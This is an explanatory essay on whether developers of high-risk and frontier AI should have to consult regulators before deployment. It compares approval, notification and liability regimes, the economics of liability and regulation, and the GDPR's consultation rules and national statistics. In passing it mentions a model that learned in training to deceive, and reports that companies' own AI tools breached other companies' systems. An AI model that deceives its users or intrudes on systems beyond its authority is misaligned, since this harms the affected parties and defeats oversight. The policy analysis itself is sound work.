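# Mandatory consultation with regulators before high-risk AI is deployed

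## What does it mean to consult a regulator before deploying an AI system?

Mandatory prior consultation is a legal duty to submit a planned system to a regulator for advice before putting it into use. It is an ex ante duty, which an organisation must meet before an activity starts, whether or not any harm follows. The main alternative is ex post liability, under which the organisation may start when it likes but must compensate people for harm afterwards. Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, imposes a consultation duty, and lawmakers in several countries are debating whether developers of the most capable AI models should have a similar one.

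### The ladder of duties

Suppose a developer has just trained a large language model and wants to release it on 1 March. The model is very good at finding software flaws, which makes it useful to companies repairing their own code and to criminals. The developer has added a filter that refuses requests to attack other people's systems, but its own testers still get past the filter in about one in fifty attempts. Lawyers use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after the planned safeguards are taken into account.

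The lightest duty requires the developer to write an impact assessment, its own analysis of the harm the model could do and the measures against that harm. The developer records the one-in-fifty figure in the assessment, keeps the document on its own server, and releases the model on 1 March. A regulator may ask to see the assessment later, quite possibly after something has gone wrong. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a document of this kind, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), for risky uses of personal data.

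A duty to publish lets researchers, journalists, customers and competitors see the figure, or whatever the developer has left unredacted, but no official has to read it. California and New York have chosen a version of this duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how both states make developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) publish a safety framework. This framework is a company's general protocol for handling severe risks, so it need not contain the one-in-fifty figure.

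Notification means telling the regulator about the model without having to wait for a reply. A developer could submit a form on 27 February and release the model on 1 March. The regulator would at least know that the model exists and whom to contact.

In prior consultation, the developer sends the regulator its assessment and asks for advice. The regulator might answer that one time in fifty is too often and suggest releasing the model to vetted security firms first. Laws differ on whether the developer must follow the advice, or even wait for it.

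A standstill period is a fixed time after the notification or submission during which the developer may not deploy the model. If the period is 60 days and the regulator receives the file on 27 February, the developer must wait until the end of April. If the regulator has not objected by then, the developer may deploy the model.

The strictest form of consultation is approval, also called licensing, which makes release unlawful until the regulator gives permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the US agencies that license aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants as its models. The aviation regulator gives two approvals, one for an aircraft's design and one for the manufacture of copies. The paper favours an early check for AI too, in which developers make a case for the safety of a release before development begins.

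The ladder ranks duties by how much freedom the developer gives up, which is not quite the same as how much they improve safety. A standstill during which nobody reviews the file may do less good than a published assessment that a hostile expert reads closely. Duties can also be combined, as when a standstill follows a bare notification or a full consultation. The distinctions are still worth keeping. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, puts "approval, licensing or filing requirements" into a single indicator, although a developer can release a system the day after filing a form but must wait for a licence where one is required.

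A duty to consult can also apply at stages other than release. "Deployment" covers putting a system to any use, including internal deployment, where the developer's own staff and software agents use a model that outsiders cannot access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start even earlier, with the training run. Companies would at first notify the government of large planned runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and in time they might need permission, as the operators of rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do.

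Now suppose that the imagined developer faces only liability. It releases the model on 1 March without having to submit documents to anyone. In July a criminal gets past the filter and uses the model to help build a computer worm, which shuts down a hospital's systems, and the hospital sues. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) works through a similar case under American law. The default standard is negligence, so the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the court would look at what the developer knew and what safeguards its competitors use. Under strict liability, which courts reserve for a few activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, the developer would have to pay damages however careful it had been.

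A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a compulsory assessment. The fine comes after the omission, but the regulator need not wait until someone is harmed. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore distinguish three tools: rules that require safe practices, penalties for breaking those rules, and damages for harm suffered. A legislature can use all three. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which reviews a proposal for AI systems that obey the law by design, describes a hybrid in which the most sensitive uses, particularly by governments, would need certification in advance. Other uses could face lighter duties such as disclosure, and liability would remain for unlawful acts. Some legislatures also consider a safe harbour, which shields a firm from some liability if it met a stated standard.

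### Five features of a regime

Two laws can require the same level of consultation but place very different constraints on deployment. Most of the difference comes from what triggers the consultation, what documents the regulator receives, how long it has to respond, what powers it has, and what happens if it doesn't respond.

The trigger is the test for whether a developer must consult the regulator, and it matters a great deal who applies it. If developers judge for themselves whether their residual risk is high enough to report, those in a hurry have a reason to decide that it isn't. A numerical threshold in the statute, or a regulator's decision to designate a model, leaves less room for this. Vague wording causes trouble whoever applies the test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress passed a law on reporting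 cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count as "critical" enough to report.

Consultation rules set what the developer must submit and how long the regulator has to respond. The developer may have to provide a one-page form, the whole impact assessment, raw test results or access to the model itself. A regulator that receives only the developer's summary can check little beyond whether the summary is internally consistent. A regulator that may pause the response period whenever it asks for more documents has much longer to respond than the statute suggests.

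Power means whether the regulator can advise, demand changes or block the deployment at the end of the consultation. Informal pressure can substitute for formal power, as when OpenAI limited a launch at the US government's request, according to the Center for American Progress. The last feature, the effect of silence, is what happens if the regulator does not answer by the deadline. Some rules then let the developer proceed, while others make it keep waiting, so an overworked regulator can delay a launch without deciding to block it.

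An American proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined in June 2026 shows why the features need to be considered together. Its central requirement is an evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If five models came due in a month and the staff could finish evaluating only two, developers could lawfully release the other three without a completed evaluation.

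### Regulating a use and regulating a model

The choice of trigger raises a more basic disagreement about what the law should regulate. Under use-based regulation, duties depend on what people do with a system. In the usual example, a company that uses software to sort job applicants has the duty whether the software is a simple scoring formula or a frontier model, but using the same frontier model to draft a birthday invitation triggers no duty. Use-based statutes often impose stricter duties on systems they classify as high-risk, though different statutes define the term differently.

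Model-based regulation places the duty on the developer based on the model's properties, before anyone knows how customers will use it. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for this approach on the grounds that dangerous capabilities are hard to detect in advance and that a model is hard to control once many people have it.

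Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, find serious faults in both approaches. Against use-based rules they make a point that is hard to answer for frontier models: if a model has learned to deceive, it probably learned this in training, and its users can neither see the defect nor repair it. The user may even be the victim. They also think such rules spread too widely. A Texas bill of 2025, H.B. 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect access to jobs, loans and similar goods. An employer who advertises a vacancy on social media relies on an algorithm that selects who sees the advertisement, and so, on a literal reading, would have had to write an assessment of it. (Ball and Ramakrishnan tell this story about a small business, which the bill as they describe it exempted. It works for a larger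 employer.)

One objection to model-based rules is that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a poor measure of danger and is getting worse. In September 2024, the month S.B. 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, along with the much smaller o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Such models also improve on many tasks when given more computing time per question, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. Training compute is also hard to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include compute spent on generating artificial training data, on a run that crashed and restarted from a saved copy, or on a model that keeps learning after release.

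A statute could name the dangerous capabilities directly instead of using a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, since finding one would bring in the regulator. In the imagined case, the developer might never have run the test that produced the one-in-fifty figure.

They propose a third approach, entity-based regulation, which covers a company because of its size or spending. Their sample clause applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI development to banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine mostly stays as safe as it was when it shipped. An entity-based law could also cover dangers outside any single model, such as theft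 of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

A spending threshold identifies which companies have a duty to consult, but the statute must still name the event that triggers it, such as a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Spending is also only a proxy for risk, so a company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixed designs.

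Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's AI Act has separate rules for the providers of general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Britain leans towards regulating uses. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a "context-based" approach in which regulators look at how people use AI in practice.

### Regulators and test bodies

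Four kinds of public body recur in this subject, and only some of them are regulators.

Data protection authorities are the national bodies that enforce the GDPR. They oversee AI systems through their use of personal data, so they may be heavily involved with a chatbot trained on people's posts but have little role in overseeing a model's ability to hack computers.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). National authorities enforce the rules for most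 other AI systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), while the European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that the EU's own institutions use.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Department of Commerce, and tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The changes that follow are "voluntary product improvements". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year and noted that it had no permanent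 head, while Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, gave its budget as $15 million. Some would like to make it a gatekeeper, but the tasks NIST lists for it include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The UK AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation within government. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, but it too depends on the companies' cooperation. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a separate regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

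Events in 2026 showed the gap between testing and legal power. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then explored government review before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in June. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that by early August, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

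## Why check beforehand instead of making developers pay for harm afterwards?

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model does already has a reason to prevent that harm, so requiring it to consult a regulator as well needs a further justification. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

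Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out the problem mathematically. A firm spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents. A firm that faces only liability instead minimises x + p(x) × s × min(h, y), where s is the probability that someone sues, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two sums are the same and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the firm counts only part of the harm and spends too little on care.

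The regulator in Shavell's model goes wrong for another reason. It cannot tell how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all firms, based on the average potential harm. Firms that pose little danger then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

### The four conditions applied to frontier AI

Shavell's example of an activity suited to liability is chopping down a tree in a backyard. The owner knows more than any agency could about that tree and the neighbour's garage. A frontier developer is in a similar position because it trained the model and ran the tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect a significant gap in information and technical skill between such companies and their regulators. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that the government's limited expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because a firm that must pay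 for accidents will use its own expertise to avoid them.

But a developer doesn't know everything about the harm its AI could do. Shavell extends the model by supposing that only the regulator knows one component of the harm. Regulation then does better than liability if that component is much larger than firms believe. A government might know from its intelligence services which criminal groups are looking for hacking tools, or it might have seen a similar safeguard fail at a rival developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability can also discourage a company from investigating its model's dangers, because under a negligence rule a written record of them could later help a plaintiff.

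They also describe a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated the prize. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models. Nine recognise the danger and wait, while the tenth underestimates it and releases its model. Liability doesn't restrain the tenth company, because it doesn't expect to pay damages.

In Shavell's model, the regulator sets a uniform standard because it knows nothing about individual firms. Prior consultation could in principle reduce that ignorance. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and each would have to give the regulator its own assessment, so the regulator could ask for different precautions from each. However, the regulator's staff may not be able to judge those assessments.

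The case for checking first is stronger when it rests on developers' limited ability to pay. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Such a firm has no more to lose from a disaster that causes ten times the damages it can pay than from one that just bankrupts it. Shavell gives collapsing dams and nuclear accidents as examples, and van der Merwe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI catastrophes. They add that judges sometimes limit damages for very large harms because the judges think "enormous" liability is unfair.

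This argument is weaker for the largest technology companies, which could pay far more than a start-up, and for everyday harms, such as a fraudulent bank transfer, which any frontier developer could pay for. Legislators could also make developers buy insurance. An insurer that monitored developers closely would charge careless ones more. But if it couldn't observe their precautions, insurance would weaken their incentive to take them, because the insurer would bear the loss. Insurers usually cap their cover, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that they could insure an unprecedented catastrophe at all.

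Developers may also avoid paying because victims can't bring or win a lawsuit. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the criminal used an AI model, let alone which one. Even if the victim finds out, the developer can blame the criminal or a company that modified the model. Courts also can't put a monetary value on some harms, such as election interference. However, a disaster on the scale that worries people most would be heavily investigated. The difficulty of tracing harm is therefore probably most serious when losses are small and scattered, while developers' inability to pay matters most when losses are huge.

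Liability is in principle cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator must review safe models as well as dangerous ones. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, which the National Academy of Engineering published in 1994, also recommends the courts for very improbable events, because they may be cheaper to run than a set of rules. But it recommends regulation where the companies responsible are too poor to pay. An AI catastrophe could be very improbable and also cause far more harm than the developer could pay for, so the two recommendations would conflict.

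With so few developers, reviewers' salaries are unlikely to be the main expense. Delay may matter much more, since the developer loses revenue and its customers go without the model. Without the delay, the hospital in the earlier example might have used the same model to find flaws in its own software.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $200 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.2%.

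The precaution costs $200 million and lowers expected harm by 0.8% of $100 billion, or $800 million, so society gains $600 million overall. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution lowers its expected damages by only 0.8% of that, or $80 million. The developer therefore skips the precaution, even though it knows all these figures.

Liability can sometimes work even if the developer could pay only a quarter of the $100 billion in damage. With $25 billion at stake, the precaution would save it an expected $200 million, exactly what the precaution costs. The chance of a successful lawsuit matters in the same way. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion would still skip the precaution if it thought its victims had less than a one-in-four chance of winning.

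Now add a review before release. The regulator finds the omission with probability q, and the developer then takes the precaution. The review also delays the release, at a cost of D million dollars. The net gain, in millions, is:

q(800 − 200) − D

If the delay costs $150 million, the review is worthwhile only if q, the probability that the regulator catches the fault, exceeds 0.25. The regulator could therefore miss the fault in nearly three cases out of four and the review would still be worthwhile.

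The formula applies only to a developer that has skipped the precaution. A regulator can't know beforehand which developers have, so it delays careful ones too. If half of all developers would have taken the precaution anyway, the average gain halves and q must exceed 0.5. If three-quarters would have, a perfect review would only break even. The case for review therefore depends a good deal on whether the trigger picks out models whose developers are likely to have skipped the precaution. Shortening the review would reduce D, but hurried reviewers may miss more.

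### Combining regulation with liability

In Shavell's model, it is best to combine a safety standard with liability when liability gives firms too little incentive but still has some effect. In one numerical example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the firm. Without liability, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70. It raises spending only at firms whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000, because liability already leads the others to spend more than $70. If firms have assets of $60,000 and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is again $86.12, and liability adds nothing.

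This suggests regulating frontier AI differently for different harms. A fairly undemanding rule may be enough where a developer could pay for the harm and victims would sue, because liability will make developers take more care than the rule requires. Where the possible harm greatly exceeds the developer's assets, the regulator can't count on that extra care and has to require the full level of care itself.

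Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found that the two approaches can complement each other, but for a different reason. They assume that firms can pay and that victims sue, but that a firm must choose its precautions before it knows where a court will draw the line between reasonable care and negligence.

As Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explained in an earlier version, extra care benefits a firm by making an accident less harmful or less likely, and by making a court less likely to find the firm negligent. If the firm knows roughly how much care the court will require, a little extra care is enough to meet that standard safely, so firms tend to take more care than they should. If the court's standard could be almost anything, extra care hardly improves the firm's prospects in court. The firm may also escape payment however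 little care it takes, so it takes too little.

They gave genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of settled law. Frontier AI is more like genetic engineering. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

In this model, a safety standard always increases care, so it helps when firms would otherwise take too little and does harm when they already take too much. When a standard helps, the regulator should set it below the ideal level of care, because liability will lead firms to make up the difference. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, showed that the argument needs one further mild assumption. A more serious limitation is that the regulator in the model sets and enforces its standard without mistakes, which would be hard with a new technology. Kolstad and colleagues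 also suggest that regulation may have to work without liability if a harm is so new that nobody could sue successfully, but people suspect that it could be catastrophic.

Unpredictable courts can also discourage useful work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider innovations that benefit society more than they benefit the firm. The risk of litigation may deter firms from such projects, so a safety standard that reduces this risk can leave society better off. A cautious developer might then welcome a review if passing it gave some protection in court. However, a developer that is safe from lawsuits has less reason to do more than the reviewer asks.

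### A model of testing, approval and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares these policies in a model of AI development. A single developer chooses the novelty of its new algorithm, meaning how far it departs from existing ones. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their harm to society is more uncertain. The developer sells licences to N identical households at a price that captures all the benefit they receive. It suffers the same harm as any one household and ignores the harm to the others.

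The model has two periods. In the first, the developer either sells the algorithm to everyone or tests it on a tiny group, and both choices reveal exactly how harmful it is. In the second, the developer either sells it to everyone or withdraws it. Let u measure the algorithm's usefulness and σ² the harm each person can expect from it. Without regulation, the developer tests first only if σ² is greater than u. A planner who counted the harm to everybody would test whenever σ² was greater than u/(N + 1), where N is the number of households. With a million households, the planner's threshold is about a million times lower than the developer's.

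The table shows which of the developer's decisions match the planner's under each policy.

| Policy | Novelty | Testing first | Release after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Wrong | Wrong | Too permissive |
| Regulator controls testing and release | Too high | Right | Right |
| Liability up to the developer's revenue | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Compulsory testing, plus liability up to revenue | Right | Right | Right |
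| Unlimited liability | Right | Right | Right |

Approval falls short because it comes after the developer has decided what to build. The regulator blocks any algorithm whose harm outweighs its benefits, but approved ones still do some harm, and the developer pays for none of it. The developer therefore builds something riskier than it should. Unlimited liability solves this by charging the developer for the harm to all households, which gives it the same goal as the planner.

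Real companies have limited assets, so Guerreiro and colleagues also consider damages capped at the developer's revenue for the period. Before a test, the cap distorts the developer's decision because it can ignore any possible harm beyond its revenue. Once a test has revealed the harm, the cap no longer matters. If the harm to others is greater than its revenue, the developer would lose all its revenue and still suffer its own share of the harm, so it withdraws the algorithm. If the harm is smaller, it pays in full. Compulsory testing therefore removes the uncertainty that would lead a developer unable to pay full damages to take excessive risks with other people's welfare.

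The combined policy matches the planner's choices only when the value of a test outweighs the benefit lost by not releasing the algorithm to everyone in the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues think this loss is small, since a test usually takes up little of an algorithm's useful life. Testing can also encourage developers to build more novel algorithms. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the unregulated developer chooses a novelty of 0.6 and releases the algorithm immediately. A planner would choose 0.16 without testing but 10.7 with it, because an algorithm that tested badly would be withdrawn after very few people had used it. A developer forced to test would also choose 10.7.

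This is an argument for compulsory testing with liability, and Guerreiro and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers wouldn't need permission to release anything. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a tiny trial reveals all the harm. A frontier model might cause no harm in a trial with a thousand volunteers and do serious damage only when a determined criminal gets hold of it. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer always pays damages up to the cap, which leaves out victims who never sue. They acknowledge that regulators would need to invest substantially in expertise and computing power to measure the harm. If tests are imperfect, somebody has to decide whether a particular test was good enough, and prior consultation is one way to give that decision to someone other than the developer.

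### Disagreement about risk and harm that nobody can undo

Weil's main argument for liability is that it works even when people disagree about the size of the risk. A regulator that must approve or refuse a model has to take a position on a question that divides experts. Suppose that, in the worked example, the chance of disaster is really 0.1% and the precaution would cut it to 0.02%. The expected benefit falls from $800 million to $80 million, which is less than the precaution's $200 million cost. Two officials whose estimates differ by this factor of ten would therefore give the developer opposite instructions. Under liability, no official has to choose between the estimates, and the developer pays if the harm occurs. Weil adds that a developer that remains liable has a reason to keep investing in safety, whereas one that has won approval has little further reason to do so.

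Weil has strict liability in mind because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built the system at all.

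Yet the developer in the worked example skips the precaution at either level of risk. Liability avoids the disagreement among officials only because the decision is left to the company, which has just a tenth of the possible loss at stake. Learning from court cases is also slow. Weil expects liability to grow with the risk as injured people bring cases, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades. That delay may be tolerable for frequent, modest accidents, but it is much less so if the first case concerns a catastrophe.

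Some harm is also beyond compensation. A developer can pay to rebuild a hospital's computer systems, but it can't compensate patients who died while the systems were down. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019) studied accidents in which victims can't be fully compensated for death or serious injury, and in which people can affect their own exposure to the danger. They found that negligence liability alone is inefficient in these cases and that the best policy may combine it with regulation. An extreme disaster could also leave no functioning company to sue, or no court to hear the case.

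The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to accept some delay, but it doesn't determine how much. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if a model would have helped hospitals fix a security flaw before criminals found it.

Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, go further and would reverse the burden of proof. Normally a company may use an AI system until somebody shows that it breaks the law. Under their proposal, high-risk AI would be unlawful by default until its developer showed that it isn't discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose and legal basis are legitimate. They argue that legal remedies after harm occurs have too often left vulnerable people with foreseeable injuries and little recourse.

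This argument holds even without a catastrophe or a bankrupt company. A bank can easily pay damages for wrongly refusing a loan, but if software made the decision, the applicant may never learn why and so never sue. The proposal is easiest to apply to systems with a definite use. A developer of software that sorts job applications can test it on past applications and report its error rates for men and women. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and nobody could prove in advance that it would be fair and accurate in all of them. Lawmakers would have to decide how much evidence was enough, and a regulator applying their rule would face the same disagreements about risk that Weil describes. But the public would not be exposed to the system while the experts disagreed, because the developer would have to wait.

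## How does prior consultation work under the GDPR, and how often is it used?

Under the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced, an organisation had to notify its national data protection authority before starting nearly any computerised use of personal data. The notification covered the purpose of the use, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any transfers abroad and an outline of the security measures. The authority entered most of these details in a public register. Countries could exempt organisations that appointed their own independent data protection official, as well as uses that were unlikely to harm anyone.

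The Directive also required "prior checking" for a much smaller group of uses. Each country decided which uses posed specific risks to people's rights, and the authority or the organisation's own official had to examine those uses before they began. The legislators expected such cases to be rare. National law determined whether the examination ended in an opinion or an authorisation, so prior checking could amount to licensing.

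The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, abolished the general duty to notify regulators. According to Recital 89, in the law's explanatory preamble, notification imposed financial and administrative burdens but did not always improve protection. A regulator can learn from a short form who is using data and for what, but not much about whether the use is dangerous. The GDPR instead requires organisations to analyse their own risky plans and bring only the most worrying ones to the authority.

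For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) conducted 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Several of them preferred the old arrangement, in which their authorities authorised research that uses sensitive data.

### The procedure in Articles 35 and 36

Suppose an insurer wants an AI model to read its customers' medical records and set their premiums. The GDPR calls the insurer the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The GDPR's duties for this use therefore fall on the insurer, even if another company built the model.

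Article 35 requires a DPIA before any use of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Three uses always require one: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National authorities must publish lists of other uses that need a DPIA, and may publish lists of uses that don't. The insurer's plan needs one because it combines automated decisions with health data.

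The DPIA must at least describe the planned use of data and its purposes, assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. If the insurer has a data protection officer (an internal adviser who must be free to disagree with management), it must ask for that officer's advice. Where appropriate, it must also ask the people affected for their views.

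If the DPIA shows a high risk of the relevant kind (which kind is disputed), Article 36 requires the insurer to consult the authority before it starts. The insurer submits the DPIA, the purposes and methods of the planned use, the safeguards, the division of responsibilities among the organisations involved, and anything else the authority requests. Organisations that jointly control the data can't leave the consultation to just one of them. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the European Central Bank, which supervises banks together with national authorities, asked whether one of these supervisors could consult on behalf of all. The EDPS answered that a national authority's consultation would not fulfil the central bank's own duty.

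An authority that thinks the plan would break the GDPR must send written advice within eight weeks of receiving the request. It can add six weeks for a complex plan if it tells the controller within a month. If the insurer submits its file on 1 March, it should hear of any objection by 26 April, or by 7 June after an extension. But the authority may pause the deadline while it waits for information. Britain kept this procedure when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes up to ten days to decide whether to accept a file. The ICO warns that a plan affecting people in EU countries may take longer than 14 weeks, because other regulators may have to be involved.

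When the authority gives written advice, it can also use any of its ordinary powers. It can warn the insurer that the plan would probably be unlawful, order changes, or ban the use. A British controller can appeal to a tribunal against a ban, but can challenge a warning only through judicial review. Member states may also require the authority's permission, as well as consultation, for tasks in the public interest, such as social protection and public health.

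Article 36 requires the authority to reply in writing only if it sees a problem. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* follows this wording, whereas the ICO undertakes to tell the controller in every case what it may and may not do. An insurer that has heard nothing by 26 April might therefore reasonably start, but the authority's silence does not protect it, because Recital 94 preserves the authority's power to intervene later, including by banning the processing. Article 36 also does not expressly say that the controller must wait out the eight weeks, although a duty to consult before starting would mean little if the controller could start the next day.

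A controller that skips a required DPIA or consultation risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures double if it disobeys an order from the authority.

### Risk before or after safeguards

Article 36(1) requires consultation if, according to the DPIA, the planned use of data would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce the risk. Read literally, this refers to the risk before safeguards, so the insurer would have to consult if its model would be high-risk without any safeguards, however good its actual ones were.

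Regulators interpret the sentence differently. The ICO tells controllers to look at the residual risk, and says they need not consult if they have reduced a high risk. Ireland's Data Protection Commission likewise expects consultation only from controllers that can't deal with the risks they have found. Recital 94 supports this reading, since it describes a controller that is "of the opinion" that it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost.

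The literal reading has some merit. Recitals can help to interpret an article, but they can't override it. Under Article 36(2), the authority must also step in particularly where the controller has "insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk". That instruction makes most sense if some controllers consult believing they have dealt with the risk and the authority then finds that they haven't. Under the regulators' interpretation, nearly everyone who consults has already admitted that a high risk remains.

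The practical objection to the literal reading is that it would create too much work. Article 35 requires a DPIA only where a high risk is likely, so most DPIAs would lead to a consultation, and the GDPR would have brought back much of the mass notification it abolished. For EU institutions, a separate 2018 regulation settles the question because the article itself makes consultation depend on the controller's opinion.

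The regulators' interpretation also has a drawback, because the controller decides whether it has to consult. Suppose the insurer scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, both on a scale from 1 to 4, and counts 9 or more as high. It gives unfair premiums a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3, for a score of 12. As a safeguard, it then decides to have an employee review every large premium increase, and it lowers the likelihood to 2. The score falls to 6, so the insurer has no duty to consult. A sceptic might expect a tired employee with hundreds of cases a day to approve almost all of them, and lower the likelihood only to 3. The score would then be 9, and the insurer would have to consult the regulator.

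Nobody outside the company sees that choice unless the authority later asks for the DPIA. Prior consultation therefore tends to select controllers that are candid or pessimistic about their own safeguards. Like liability, it misses controllers that overestimate their safeguards, even though they would gain most from a second opinion.

### How often organisations consult

*The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, October 2020) is the most detailed comparison of national figures. It reports the answers that data protection authorities gave to GDPR.pl, a Polish data protection website. It also gives the number of fines that some of the authorities had imposed. The rates per million people in the table use 2020 populations.

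| Country | Requests for consultation | Requests per million people | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | 9 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | 3 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 0.01 | 26 |
| Poland | None that led to advice | – | 9 |

If German organisations had consulted at the same rate per person as Finnish ones, Germany would have had about 1,350 requests instead of one. It seems unlikely that Finland, with a fifteenth of Germany's population, had ninety times as many plans whose risks organisations could not reduce.

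Some of the gap may come from how requests were counted. The figures cover only the authorities that replied, and Osiej and Czarnecki don't define what counts as a request. The Polish authority told them it had received a few letters headed "request for prior consultation" which turned out to be ordinary questions about data protection law. It didn't count these as valid requests, but another authority might have. The German figure is also doubtful because Germany has separate authorities in its federal states, and it isn't clear whether all of them contributed to the total.

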